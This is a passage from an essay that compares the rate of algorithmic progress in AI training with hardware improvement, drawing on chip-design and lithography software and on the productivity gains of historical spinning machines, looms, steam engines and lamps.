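Suppose α is 0.1 and a method reaches an excess loss of 1 with 10^20 operations, so that A is 100. If a better method lowers the excess loss by 6.7 percent at every budget, A falls to 93.3. The better method needs 93.3^10 operations, or about 5 × 10^19, to reach an excess loss of 1, half as many as before. In general, the required compute falls by a factor of (A_old / A_new)^(1/α). Researchers calculate the compute required by the methods of successive years, plot it on a logarithmic scale and fit a line. The slope gives the halving time, which is how long the required compute takes to fall by half.

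Because α is small, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. In this example, a 10 percent error in the excess loss changes the estimated compute by a factor of 2.6. The calculation also holds only if the old and new methods have the same α. If the new method has a larger α, the factor by which it reduces compute grows with the amount of compute used, so a single number can't describe the reduction.

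### Estimates from 2020 to 2024

For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained neural networks of various designs and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of photographs from a collection called ImageNet. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times fewer training operations to reach that accuracy, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as much computation per pass. This is equivalent to the required computation halving every 16 months. Hardware doubling every two years would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

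The measured gain in training efficiency depends on small choices about how the networks are trained. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks' parameter adjustments shrank during training, which often raised those networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

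The choice of target matters even more, because a harder target makes algorithms look more important, as it does in chess. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that this choice could change Hernandez and Brown's rate about tenfold. They instead fitted a statistical model to 124 published ImageNet classifiers, using the accuracy, compute, training data and year of each. They estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, equivalent to an eightfold to 1.4-fold improvement per year.

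Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Many forecasts that assume threefold progress a year rely on this work. Extending the trend over the nine years from 2014 implies a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

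Anson Ho and his co-authors warned that some improvements might work only at large scales, and that their method could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text. Versions of their model that let the exponents change over time fitted the data almost as well as the one they chose. The chosen model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction. Ho, the lead author, has since acknowledged in a newsletter for Epoch AI that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

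### Replacing modern components with old ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain. They concentrated on the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and on the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which the transformer replaced after 2017. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can refer back to every earlier word directly.

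Researchers started with a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions, including the rule for updating parameters and the method for keeping track of word order. After each replacement, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

The gains also overlapped. If they had simply multiplied, the modern transformer would have needed 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured saving was only 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for innovations outside the experiments, such as better training text, raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small to explain the overall gain.

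### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. With a floor of 1.9 on the loss, they fitted these curves for the LSTM and for a transformer with early-style components:

excess loss (LSTM) = 39.7 / C^0.067

excess loss (transformer) = 74.9 / C^0.089

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Solving the two equations for equal loss gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer:

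| Transformer's compute | Excess loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.8 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 1.9 | 6 × 10^19 | 62 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 3 × 10^22 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 0.8 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

Each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the transformer's advantage. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent algorithm, like binary search. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 operations, so the rows after the first are extrapolations.

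Developers did not get the full 1,300-fold saving at first because they divided their compute badly between model size and training text. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of words in the training text. Under a 2020 rule known as Kaplan scaling, a developer with 100 times more compute would use about 29 times more parameters but only 3.5 times more text. In 2022 other researchers found that both should grow about equally, which would mean tenfold in this case. This rule became known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results at the scales the Kaplan researchers tested, but following the older one wastes more compute in much larger training runs.

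| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Share of total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The whole reconstructed gain averages 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. It is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and they suggest that better training text or many small innovations could explain the difference. For models trained with only 10^16 operations, the gain over the same period might be as little as 20-fold.

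This means that measured progress can continue for years without any new ideas. Suppose developers adopt one improved kind of transformer and then only train larger versions of it, using 4.1 times more compute each year, the historical trend for notable models. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows that the developers' methods have stopped improving. Much of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured could have arisen in the same way, since compute was growing throughout the period they studied.

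The size of the effect is very uncertain. The two exponents differ by only about 0.02, and if that difference were a quarter larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and comparatively little effort on large LSTMs, so the gap might shrink if someone found better settings for LSTMs.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that Gundlach and colleagues may still understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. They treated mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. One other study estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and another a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute.

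Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought calculated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Forethought based the 13-month figure on a 155-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, but Gundlach dates that gain to 2012–2023, which would make the doubling time 18 months.

The distortion is smaller if the reference method is recent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a company that trains one model with 10^25 operations and the next year's with 3 × 10^25. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, the gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could also run its new methods on the old budget. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations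 to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold. These numbers are invented, and Davidson has asked companies to publish real ones.

At least one developer tests directly whether the benefit of a change to training depends on model size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers tried every proposed change to the training recipe on a series of increasingly large models. For each size, they calculated how much compute their existing method would have needed to reach the same loss. They accepted a change only if it reliably saved compute across sizes.

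### Rival estimates

Several recent estimates are much higher than threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale and estimates ninefold annual progress among those with the best algorithms, with a range of 3 to 40. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the minimum compute needed for a given capability falls after a model first reaches it.

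These methods often depend on a handful of models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year. The title of MIRI's analysis gives a 60-fold gain a year, which comes from a subjectively weighted average, but the median trend in its data is 16-fold a year.

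In an Epoch AI newsletter of February 2026, Ho's personal best guess was that efficiency improved tenfold a year, including improvements made after a model's initial training. His 80 percent interval ran from twofold to 50-fold. He explained that a tenfold rate seems strange because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 should be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. Ho thought that better data and scale-dependent algorithms probably both contributed, but was not sure that they could explain the whole gain. Models had kept improving in the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence cannot easily explain.

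Steven Byrnes reached a much lower figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Leaving aside the transformer itself, he estimated that improvements to the core learning algorithm had saved a factor of ten at most since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Byrnes says that he has no experience of training language models, and he tested the estimate against a single example. A program called nanochat can match GPT-2's performance for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. He suggested that this 600-fold saving might consist of the following factors:

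- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 from software that makes fuller use of the chips
- 8 from better training text

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, gives more direct evidence. Volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach found that they had made training about 30 times faster, almost entirely by reducing the number of operations. He spread this gain over the years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, which gives 1.6-fold a year. Over the roughly two years of the competition, it would be more than fivefold a year. The longer period is reasonable if the volunteers were mostly applying ideas developed since 2019. However, some of their tricks work only for very small models.

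### Better data and post-training

All these estimates are harder to interpret because researchers improved the training text as well as the algorithms. Early developers used fairly raw web pages, while recent ones filter them heavily and add text written by experts or other models. In *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge pointed out that "algorithmic progress" usually means whatever progress growth in compute does not explain, and argued that much of it comes from data.

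*Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data* (Patel and Han, September 2026), the most recent measurement of training efficiency, separates the effect of newer data from that of newer training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different texts. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65.

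A gain of 1.57-fold a year is about 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12 by 3.7. The result also depends on the tests. One collection of text includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, which may do little for questions about everyday English. Careful filtering probably helps small models most, because they have little room for useless information, while large models need so much text that strict filtering would leave too little. Patel and Han also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within the chips' memory, which their experiment could not measure.

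Some improvements are hard to attribute to either the data or the algorithm. GPT-2's developers made perhaps ten or more passes through a small collection of text, whereas a modern copy is usually trained on each document once. Gundlach estimates that improving the text without adding more of it accounted for a factor of two to four, and that the rest of the apparent data gain came from using more text and using it better.

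Distillation, which trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), makes the measure even harder to interpret. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. The apparent 33-fold algorithmic gain leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A developer whose budget was too small to train the teacher could not have produced the student this way.

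Post-training is whatever developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, such as rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. It has produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On some tests, the first reasoning models improved on earlier models by as much as about ten times more training compute would have. They also use much more compute for each answer, which a measure of training compute alone leaves out. If no amount of ordinary training would have given an older model the same ability, the improvement can't be expressed as a finite multiple of training compute. The benefit of post-training may also depend on scale, because a model learns little from rewards unless it already succeeds some of the time. There is too little public information about post-training compute to measure a trend.

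Measuring progress by the price of using AI avoids some of these problems but adds others. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for some of that. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to exclude both effects and estimated that the remaining fall was about threefold a year. Byrnes accepts this estimate but attributes the fall mostly to distillation from ever-larger models. If that is right, the efficiency of running models depends partly on growth in training compute.

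### AI algorithms beside AI chips

The table compares these estimates with the 41 percent a year by which AI chips have improved in operations per dollar.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Doubling time | Algorithm rate ÷ hardware rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, up to 10^19 operations | 1.57-fold | 18 months | 1.3 |
| Gundlach, NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6-fold | 17 months | 1.4 |
| Hernandez and Brown, AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 1.5 |
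| Gundlach and colleagues, with growing compute | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 2.1 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 2.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 2.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9-fold | 3.8 months | 6.4 |
| Ho, personal best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 6.7 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 12 |

Only the first three estimates fall within Hanson's factor of two, and all three use a small budget or an old target. They resemble the results for SAT and optimization solvers. The estimates that include the growing budgets of leading developers put algorithms further ahead of hardware, and the highest ones also include much of the gain from data and post-training. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as algorithmic progress. Byrnes guesses that for nanochat, better learning algorithms alone improved at 0.9 times the hardware rate, while everything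 except hardware improved at 2.6 times.

Some improvements, such as lower-precision arithmetic, could count as both hardware and algorithmic progress, so multiplying the two estimates would count them twice. Byrnes suspects that some of the fourfold annual progress claimed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes from this kind of double counting.

Because algorithmic gains depend on scale, better hardware can cause algorithmic progress, but this does not make the two rates equal. Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year mostly because budgets grew, since a dollar bought only 41 percent more computation each year. If compute had grown only as fast as chips improved, the measured advantage over the LSTM would have risen by about 13 percent a year instead of 63 percent. On a logarithmic scale, 13 percent is about a third of the 41 percent hardware rate.

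## Chip design: algorithms that make hardware better

Hardware can speed up algorithmic progress, but new algorithms could also make each generation of chips possible. Hanson doubted the second explanation in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* because it was not the story he had heard.

Two of his readers on Overcoming Bias disagreed about it. One said a former co-worker in chip-design software thought that manufacturing advances relied on programs that prepare the printing patterns, lay out the circuits and search images of finished chips for defects. The other answered that this software was not groundbreaking, and that existing programs could easily design chips for a 5-nanometre process, then several generations away. This reader said the industry was always waiting for physicists and chemists to find new ways of printing.

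### From a description to a layout

Engineers describe what a chip should do in a language such as Verilog, which resembles ordinary program code. Software then turns the description into a layout:

- Logic synthesis translates the description into a list of gates (small standard circuits) and the connections between them.
- Placement gives a position to every gate and to larger blocks such as memories.
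- Routing draws the wires that join them, on several layers, without letting any two touch by accident.
- Timing checks add up the delays along each path and compare the total with the time between ticks of the chip's clock.

If the clock ticks every 1.3 nanoseconds and the slowest signal takes 1.4, the design misses its target by 0.1 nanoseconds. Engineers can move gates closer together, use stronger ones or accept a slower clock. Each repair can cause a timing problem on another path, so they repeat the later design steps many times. *Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation* (Kahng, 2018) cites an estimate that this work takes up to 60 percent of design time.

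Nobody knows a fast way to find the best placement of components on a large chip, so the software uses shortcuts that usually give good layouts but can be erratic. When engineers raised the target speed of one small processor by 10 megahertz, near its maximum speed, its area changed by as much as 6 percent.

### Printing features smaller than the wavelength of light

Chip makers print a layout by projecting light from a patterned plate, the mask, onto a light-sensitive layer on the wafer. The smallest feature they can print is

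smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

In the formula *CD = k₁ • λ / NA*, CD is the size of the smallest feature that can be printed on a chip, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how much light the lens collects, and k₁ covers everything else in the process. ASML, which makes the printing machines, gives a physical limit of 0.25 for k₁. With a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, lowering k₁ from 0.8 to 0.25 shrinks the smallest feature from 114 nanometres to 36.

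Near that limit the image blurs, so lines come out too short and corners too round. Computational lithography compensates by deforming the mask. At first, engineers followed fixed rules, such as widening the end of each line into a hammerhead. Newer programs simulate the printed image, compare it with the intended one, shift the edges of the mask shapes and repeat. According to ASML's *Computational lithography*, such corrections became essential with the 130-nanometre generation, and chip makers could not manufacture the latest generations without them. ASML sells this software, but the formula supports the general point.

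The formula also limits how much of the improvement can be attributed to software. Over the decades before extreme ultraviolet light, the wavelength fell from 436 to 193 nanometres, the aperture rose from 0.18 to 1.35, and k₁ fell from 0.8 to roughly its limit for a single exposure. These are factors of 2.3, 7.5 and 3.2, so k₁ accounts for 29 percent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Software accounts for only part of that, because k₁ also depends on the light-sensitive material and the angle of the light. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes an illuminator with 4,000 separately adjustable mirrors. Extreme ultraviolet light then cut the wavelength 14-fold. The aperture dropped to 0.33, but the smallest feature at a given k₁ still became 3.5 times smaller, slightly more than the 3.2-fold improvement from k₁ over the earlier decades.

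Some of these algorithms also depended on better hardware. Inverse lithography starts from the desired print and searches for a mask that would produce it, often one with curved shapes that no engineer would think to draw. Researchers proposed the idea in 1981, but it took about ten times as much computing as ordinary correction, and the machines that wrote masks were slow at drawing curves. It became practical for whole chips only in 2019, with GPUs and a new kind of mask writer, and it now helps to print faster chips.

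NVIDIA estimates that computing the masks for one chip can take 30 million hours of CPU time, and that 350 GPU systems can replace 40,000 CPU systems for this work. The number of machines falls 114-fold, but the savings are much smaller. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its lithography software improves cost-effectiveness or turnaround time at the chip maker TSMC by 20 to 50 percent.

### The design-cost model

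The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's shared timetable, tried to estimate how much money better design methods save. Its *2001 Design* (2001) called design cost the greatest threat to the roadmap and introduced a model of it. Its *Design* (2011) used the model to estimate that the hardware design of a chip for portable devices cost $25.7 million, and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the advances made between 1993 and 2009.

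The calculation is simple:

design cost = cost of one designer for a year × number of gates / gates per designer per year

The chip had 48.9 million gates. The consultancy Gartner Dataquest estimated that a designer could complete 4,000 gates a year in 1990, and the model uses 1.2 million for 2011. The chip therefore took about 41 designer-years, compared with 12,225 at the 1990 rate. Each designer-year cost roughly $630,000 in salary, overheads and software licences. The design costs at the two rates differ 300-fold because the model assumes a 300-fold rise in productivity.

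Better software provided only part of that rise. Grouping the model's separate improvements gives the following:

| Source of the gain | Productivity factor | Share, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing blocks from earlier designs | 18.3 | 51% |
| Design software and modelling methods | 5.0 | 28% |
| Building chips from many identical cores | 2.0 | 12% |
| Engineers who take a block through every step | 1.6 | 9% |
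| Total | 300 | 100% |

If the industry had made every gain except the fivefold one from software, the chip would have cost about $129 million. That probably understates the value of software, since designers also need it to fit reused blocks together. Still, a fivefold gain between 1990 and 2011 is 8 percent a year, compared with 31 percent for total design productivity and 41 percent for a component count that doubles every two years.

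No company would have spent $7.7 billion, and the ITRS acknowledged that firms might instead have put less into their chips, so the figure is not a realistic estimate of what would have happened without the advances. The estimate also changed greatly in two years. ITRS (2009) had given $15.7 million with the advances and about $1.8 billion without them. Both estimates came from specialists who thought the industry invested too little in design methods compared with manufacturing, so they had a stake in the answer.

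Kahng, who worked on the roadmap himself, identified another bias in the model, which always assumed that future advances would arrive in time to hold the cost of a design to several tens of millions of dollars. Actual costs rose far above the forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports one recent estimate. That figure assumes that designers use no AI tools, and large companies save money by reusing earlier work.

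### Whether fabrication was the real wait

The overrun in design costs supports the view that everyone was waiting for new printing techniques. Design methods fell behind the roadmap, and manufacturers introduced new processes anyway. They are still waiting for equipment that no algorithm can supply. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* that the leading chip makers want masks twice the present size, so that the newest machines can print large processors without stitching two exposures together. The change may take years even with all of them supporting it.

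Poor design algorithms can reduce the hardware progress that buyers see, even when manufacturing is on time. The ITRS pointed out that manufacturing a chip takes weeks, whereas designing and checking it takes months or years and is much harder to schedule. A new process is also worth less if designers cannot exploit it. Kahng describes a "design capability gap" between the transistor density a process offers and the density finished designs achieve.

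Chip printing also depends on computation, not only on the physics and chemistry assumed in the objection. By 2013, when Hanson's readers had their exchange, it had required computed masks for more than a decade.

### Google's chip-placement method

In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning system, later named AlphaChip, needed less than six hours to arrange a chip's large blocks at least as well as human experts. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time on a grid. A program then scores the finished layout for wire length, crowding and congestion, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring layouts more likely.

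Critics argued that an older method, simulated annealing, did better than reinforcement learning. A 2022 study inside Google and *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) both reached this conclusion. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the ones that improve it. Early on, it also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, so that it does not get stuck.

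Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the outside critics' tests had skipped AlphaChip's preliminary training on other chips, used too little computing power, perhaps stopped some runs too early, and relied on outdated manufacturing processes. They also said that a second Google team had reproduced the *Nature* results before releasing the code.

Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests with Google's pre-trained version, twice the suggested amount of training and some 7-nanometre designs. In nine comparisons, annealing had the best score six times and AlphaChip three. Annealing also gave shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine, although AlphaChip usually did better on total timing errors. The results for a four-core processor were as follows:

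| Method | Wire length (AlphaChip = 100) | Power | Slowest path misses target by | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 100 | 4.57 watts | 0.230 ns | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 87 | 4.51 watts | 0.230 ns | 896 CPU-hours |
| Commercial software | 70 | 4.43 watts | 0.144 ns | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 78 | 4.47 watts | 0.097 ns | Under 12 hours of work |

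This is good evidence against a general advantage for AlphaChip, but it does not settle how well AlphaChip works on Google's own processors, whose designs are not public. Cheng and colleagues also left out a newer version that Google now recommends, which uses a different program to place the small gates. They complain, however, that Google had not released all of its data and code by November 2025.

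The dispute matters less to the pace of hardware progress than its prominence suggests. This processor's target clock cycle was 1.3 nanoseconds, so the human layout could run about 10 percent faster than AlphaChip's while using 2 percent less power. Hardware has improved by 41 percent a year over the long run, so a 10 percent gain equals about three months of progress.

### AI tools in 2025 and 2026

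AlphaEvolve, another Google system, improves code by trial and error. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, an engineer supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores it. A language model proposes changes, the test scores each new version, and the best correct versions become starting points for further changes.

Google announced in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. The saving was small, and the ordinary synthesis software found it independently. AlphaEvolve also made a piece of low-level code 23 percent faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini model by 1 percent. The faster code is algorithmic progress rather than hardware progress, because the chip did not change. The same is true of *Beyond Experience* (2026), which applies evolutionary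 search to low-level code for another kind of AI chip.

Language models can also write circuit descriptions in languages such as Verilog. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) describes training an open model on 10,000 Verilog examples and testing it on 156 problems, using a simulator to check whether each circuit works. Such tests do not measure whether the resulting chips are faster or cheaper.

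In manufacturing, NVIDIA reports that its software makes TSMC's chemistry simulations 50 times faster on average, which should help in the search for new materials. But someone still has to make and test each promising material. If simulation took up a tenth of a project's time, making it 50 times faster would shorten the project by less than 10 percent.

### Why design software does not set the pace

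Faster design would bring each chip out sooner but would not necessarily make chips improve at a faster rate. The ITRS suggested, as a rough rule, that a week of design time is worth 1 percent of performance. If new software permanently cut ten weeks from every design, chips would be about 10 percent better at any given date than without it, but they would still improve at the same annual rate. To raise that rate, the software would have to save more time with each generation, or make new manufacturing processes arrive sooner.

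The early history of chips is also evidence against algorithms as the driver of hardware progress. The number of components on a chip was already doubling every year in the 1960s, when engineers still drew layouts largely by hand. As chips grew, engineers could no longer design them manually or print the smallest features without computed masks. Hardware progress came to depend on better algorithms, but that does not mean the two improved at the same rate. Hardware progress would probably slow if design and lithography algorithms stopped improving for a long time, but much faster improvement in them would soon leave chip makers waiting for new machines and materials.

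## Machines for spinning, lighting and clerical work

Manufacturers were replacing hand work with machines long before computer chips existed, and historians have measured how fast some of those machines improved. The fastest improvement was about 7 percent a year over several decades, compared with 41 percent for computer hardware. Calculation also improved slowly for a century with mechanical aids, before progress sped up abruptly in the 1940s.

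### Spinning

To spin cotton, a worker draws out a loose rope of fibres, twists it into yarn and winds the yarn onto a spindle. A hand wheel has one spindle. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of the mid-1760s let one person work many spindles at once, and Samuel Crompton's mule of about 1779 did the same for finer yarn. Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022), in *After the great inventions*, estimated output in hanks, which are lengths of 840 yards:

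| Machine | Date | Spindles | Hanks per spindle per day | Hanks per worker per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand wheel | 1760s | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Jenny | 1770s | 16 | 1.6 | 26 |
| Hand-powered mule | 1770s | 48 | 1.25 | 40 |
| Hand-powered mule | 1790s | 169 | 1.25 | 141 |
| Power-assisted mule | early 1830s | 298 | 3 | 828 |

Output per worker in spinning rose about 103-fold in nearly 70 years, or 7 percent a year. The famous inventions account for less of this than the improvements that followed. The first mules produced five times as much per worker as the hand wheel, and better mules then raised output per worker another 21-fold. Between the 1790s and the early 1830s, the average number of spindles per mule rose 76 percent, each worker looked after 39 percent more mules, and each spindle made 2.4 times as much yarn.

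A 16-spindle jenny made only 3.2 times as much yarn as a spinning wheel, though some historians have assumed that an 80-spindle jenny made 80 times as much. Each of the 16 spindles was a fifth as productive as the wheel's. Machines could not match human fingers at drawing out the fibres, so threads broke and the spinner had to stop to mend them. In computing, by contrast, performance has at times grown faster than the number of components.

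Munro (2012), in *The Industrial Revolution in Consumer Goods*, gives a steeper series for the hours needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton. An Indian hand spinner took more than 50,000 hours, Crompton's first mule took 2,000, a water-powered mule of 1800 took 300, and Richard Roberts's self-acting (automatic) mule of 1825 took 135. The starting point is misleading. The same figures appear in an older history, and Maw and colleagues object that they refer to very fine yarn, which nobody in Britain made before the mule. At their rate for coarse yarn, a hand spinner working 12-hour days would have needed about 2,400 hours. The choice of yarn therefore changes the starting point about 20-fold, much as the choice of input size changes the measured progress of an algorithm.

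The later figures are easier to compare. They imply a gain of 6 percent a year from 1779 to 1825, close to the rate for mules in the table. Progress then slowed to 0.8 percent a year between Roberts's mule and the machines of 1972, which still needed 40 hours.

Other workers had to clean and straighten the cotton before anyone could spin it. Maw and colleagues counted these workers as well as the spinners, and found that yearly output per worker rose from 94 pounds of yarn with hand spinning to 2,919 pounds in 1850. This 31-fold gain doesn't account for the shift to finer yarn.

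### Weaving and the steps left to people

A weaver passes a shuttle, which trails a thread, back and forth between two sets of lengthwise threads. The first power looms automated these motions, but a person still had to replace the bobbin when the shuttle ran out of thread, mend broken threads and free stuck shuttles.

*More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen 2008) models how such stops limit output. Suppose a loom runs for four minutes before it needs a new bobbin, and the change takes one minute, so it runs 80 percent of the time. At double speed it empties the bobbin in two minutes and runs 67 percent of the time, so output rises by two-thirds instead of doubling. Even an infinitely fast loom would make only five times as much cloth as the original, because each bobbin would still take a minute to change. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit on the speedup from extra processor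 cores.

An American weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth in an hour as one a century earlier, a gain of 3.3 percent a year. The later weaver ran seven or eight power looms instead of one handloom, so each loom was only about three times as productive. Skill mattered a great deal, since a new weaver might keep a loom running just 20 percent of the time. Bessen concludes that much of the shift towards fewer workers per loom came from what weavers learned on the job rather than from the inventions.

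The steps that people still had to do slowed progress but did not stop it. At the end of the nineteenth century, the Northrop loom began replacing bobbins automatically. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, finds that output per hour in American cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011. This growth averaged 3.4 percent a year, with no sign of the slowdown seen in Munro's spinning figures.

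Manufacturers were also slow to adopt the power loom. Edmund Cartwright patented one in 1785, but it jerked and broke threads, and inventors were still making major improvements in the 1840s. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), Britain had more handloom weavers than cotton factory workers until 1833.

### Steam engines and lamps

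Steam engines can be compared by the coal they burn to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Fifteen engines at Newcastle in 1769 burned about 30 pounds, based on the average in *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*. John Smeaton tested a small model, changing one part at a time, and by 1772 had built an engine that needed about 17.6 pounds. These engines wasted heat because they warmed and cooled the same cylinder on every stroke. James Watt drew the used steam into a separate cold chamber, so the cylinder could stay hot. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) reports that Smeaton found a Watt engine burned 8.8 pounds, half as much as his own best engine.

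Figures in *The Cornish Pumping Engine* imply that seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall burned an average of about 8.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1793, assuming the usual 84-pound bushel. Efficiency had improved by 5.4 percent a year since 1769. A typical ocean steamship of the 1860s still burned five pounds, according to Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023). Ships' engines are not directly comparable with mine pumps, but these figures suggest an average gain of about 2 percent a year between 1769 and the 1860s.

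Engineers could not have kept improving steam engines as fast as computers have improved for long. A pound of good coal contains about five horsepower-hours of energy, so even an engine that turned all of it into work would be only about 150 times as efficient as the engines of 1769. Computer hardware improves that much in under 15 years. The real limit for steam engines is lower, because no heat engine can turn all of its heat into work.

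Lighting improved for longer. In a 1996 study, Nordhaus estimated that an hour's wage bought about 45,000 times as much light in 1992 as in 1800, a gain of 5.7 percent a year. Part of this gain came from higher wages. Adjusted for inflation, a given sum bought about 3,500 times as much light, a gain of 4.3 percent a year.

A candle gives less than 0.1 lumens (units of visible light) per watt. Edison's bulbs of the 1880s gave about 2.6, and ordinary bulbs stayed near 12 from the 1920s to the 1980s. A hotter filament shines more efficiently but burns out sooner. Compact fluorescent lamps, which do not rely on a glowing filament, reached about 68 by 1992. White light cannot exceed roughly 300 lumens per watt, so efficiency could rise at most four- or fivefold from there.

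| Measure | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton yarn per worker | 1760s–early 1830s | 103-fold | 7% |
| Fine yarn per hour of work | 1779–1825 | 15-fold | 6% |
| Fine yarn per hour of work | 1825–1972 | 3.4-fold | 0.8% |
| Cloth per weaver-hour | 1802–1902 | 25-fold | 3.3% |
| Cotton textiles per hour of work | 1810–2011 | 800-fold | 3.4% |
| Steam power per pound of coal | 1769–1793 | 3.5-fold | 5.4% |
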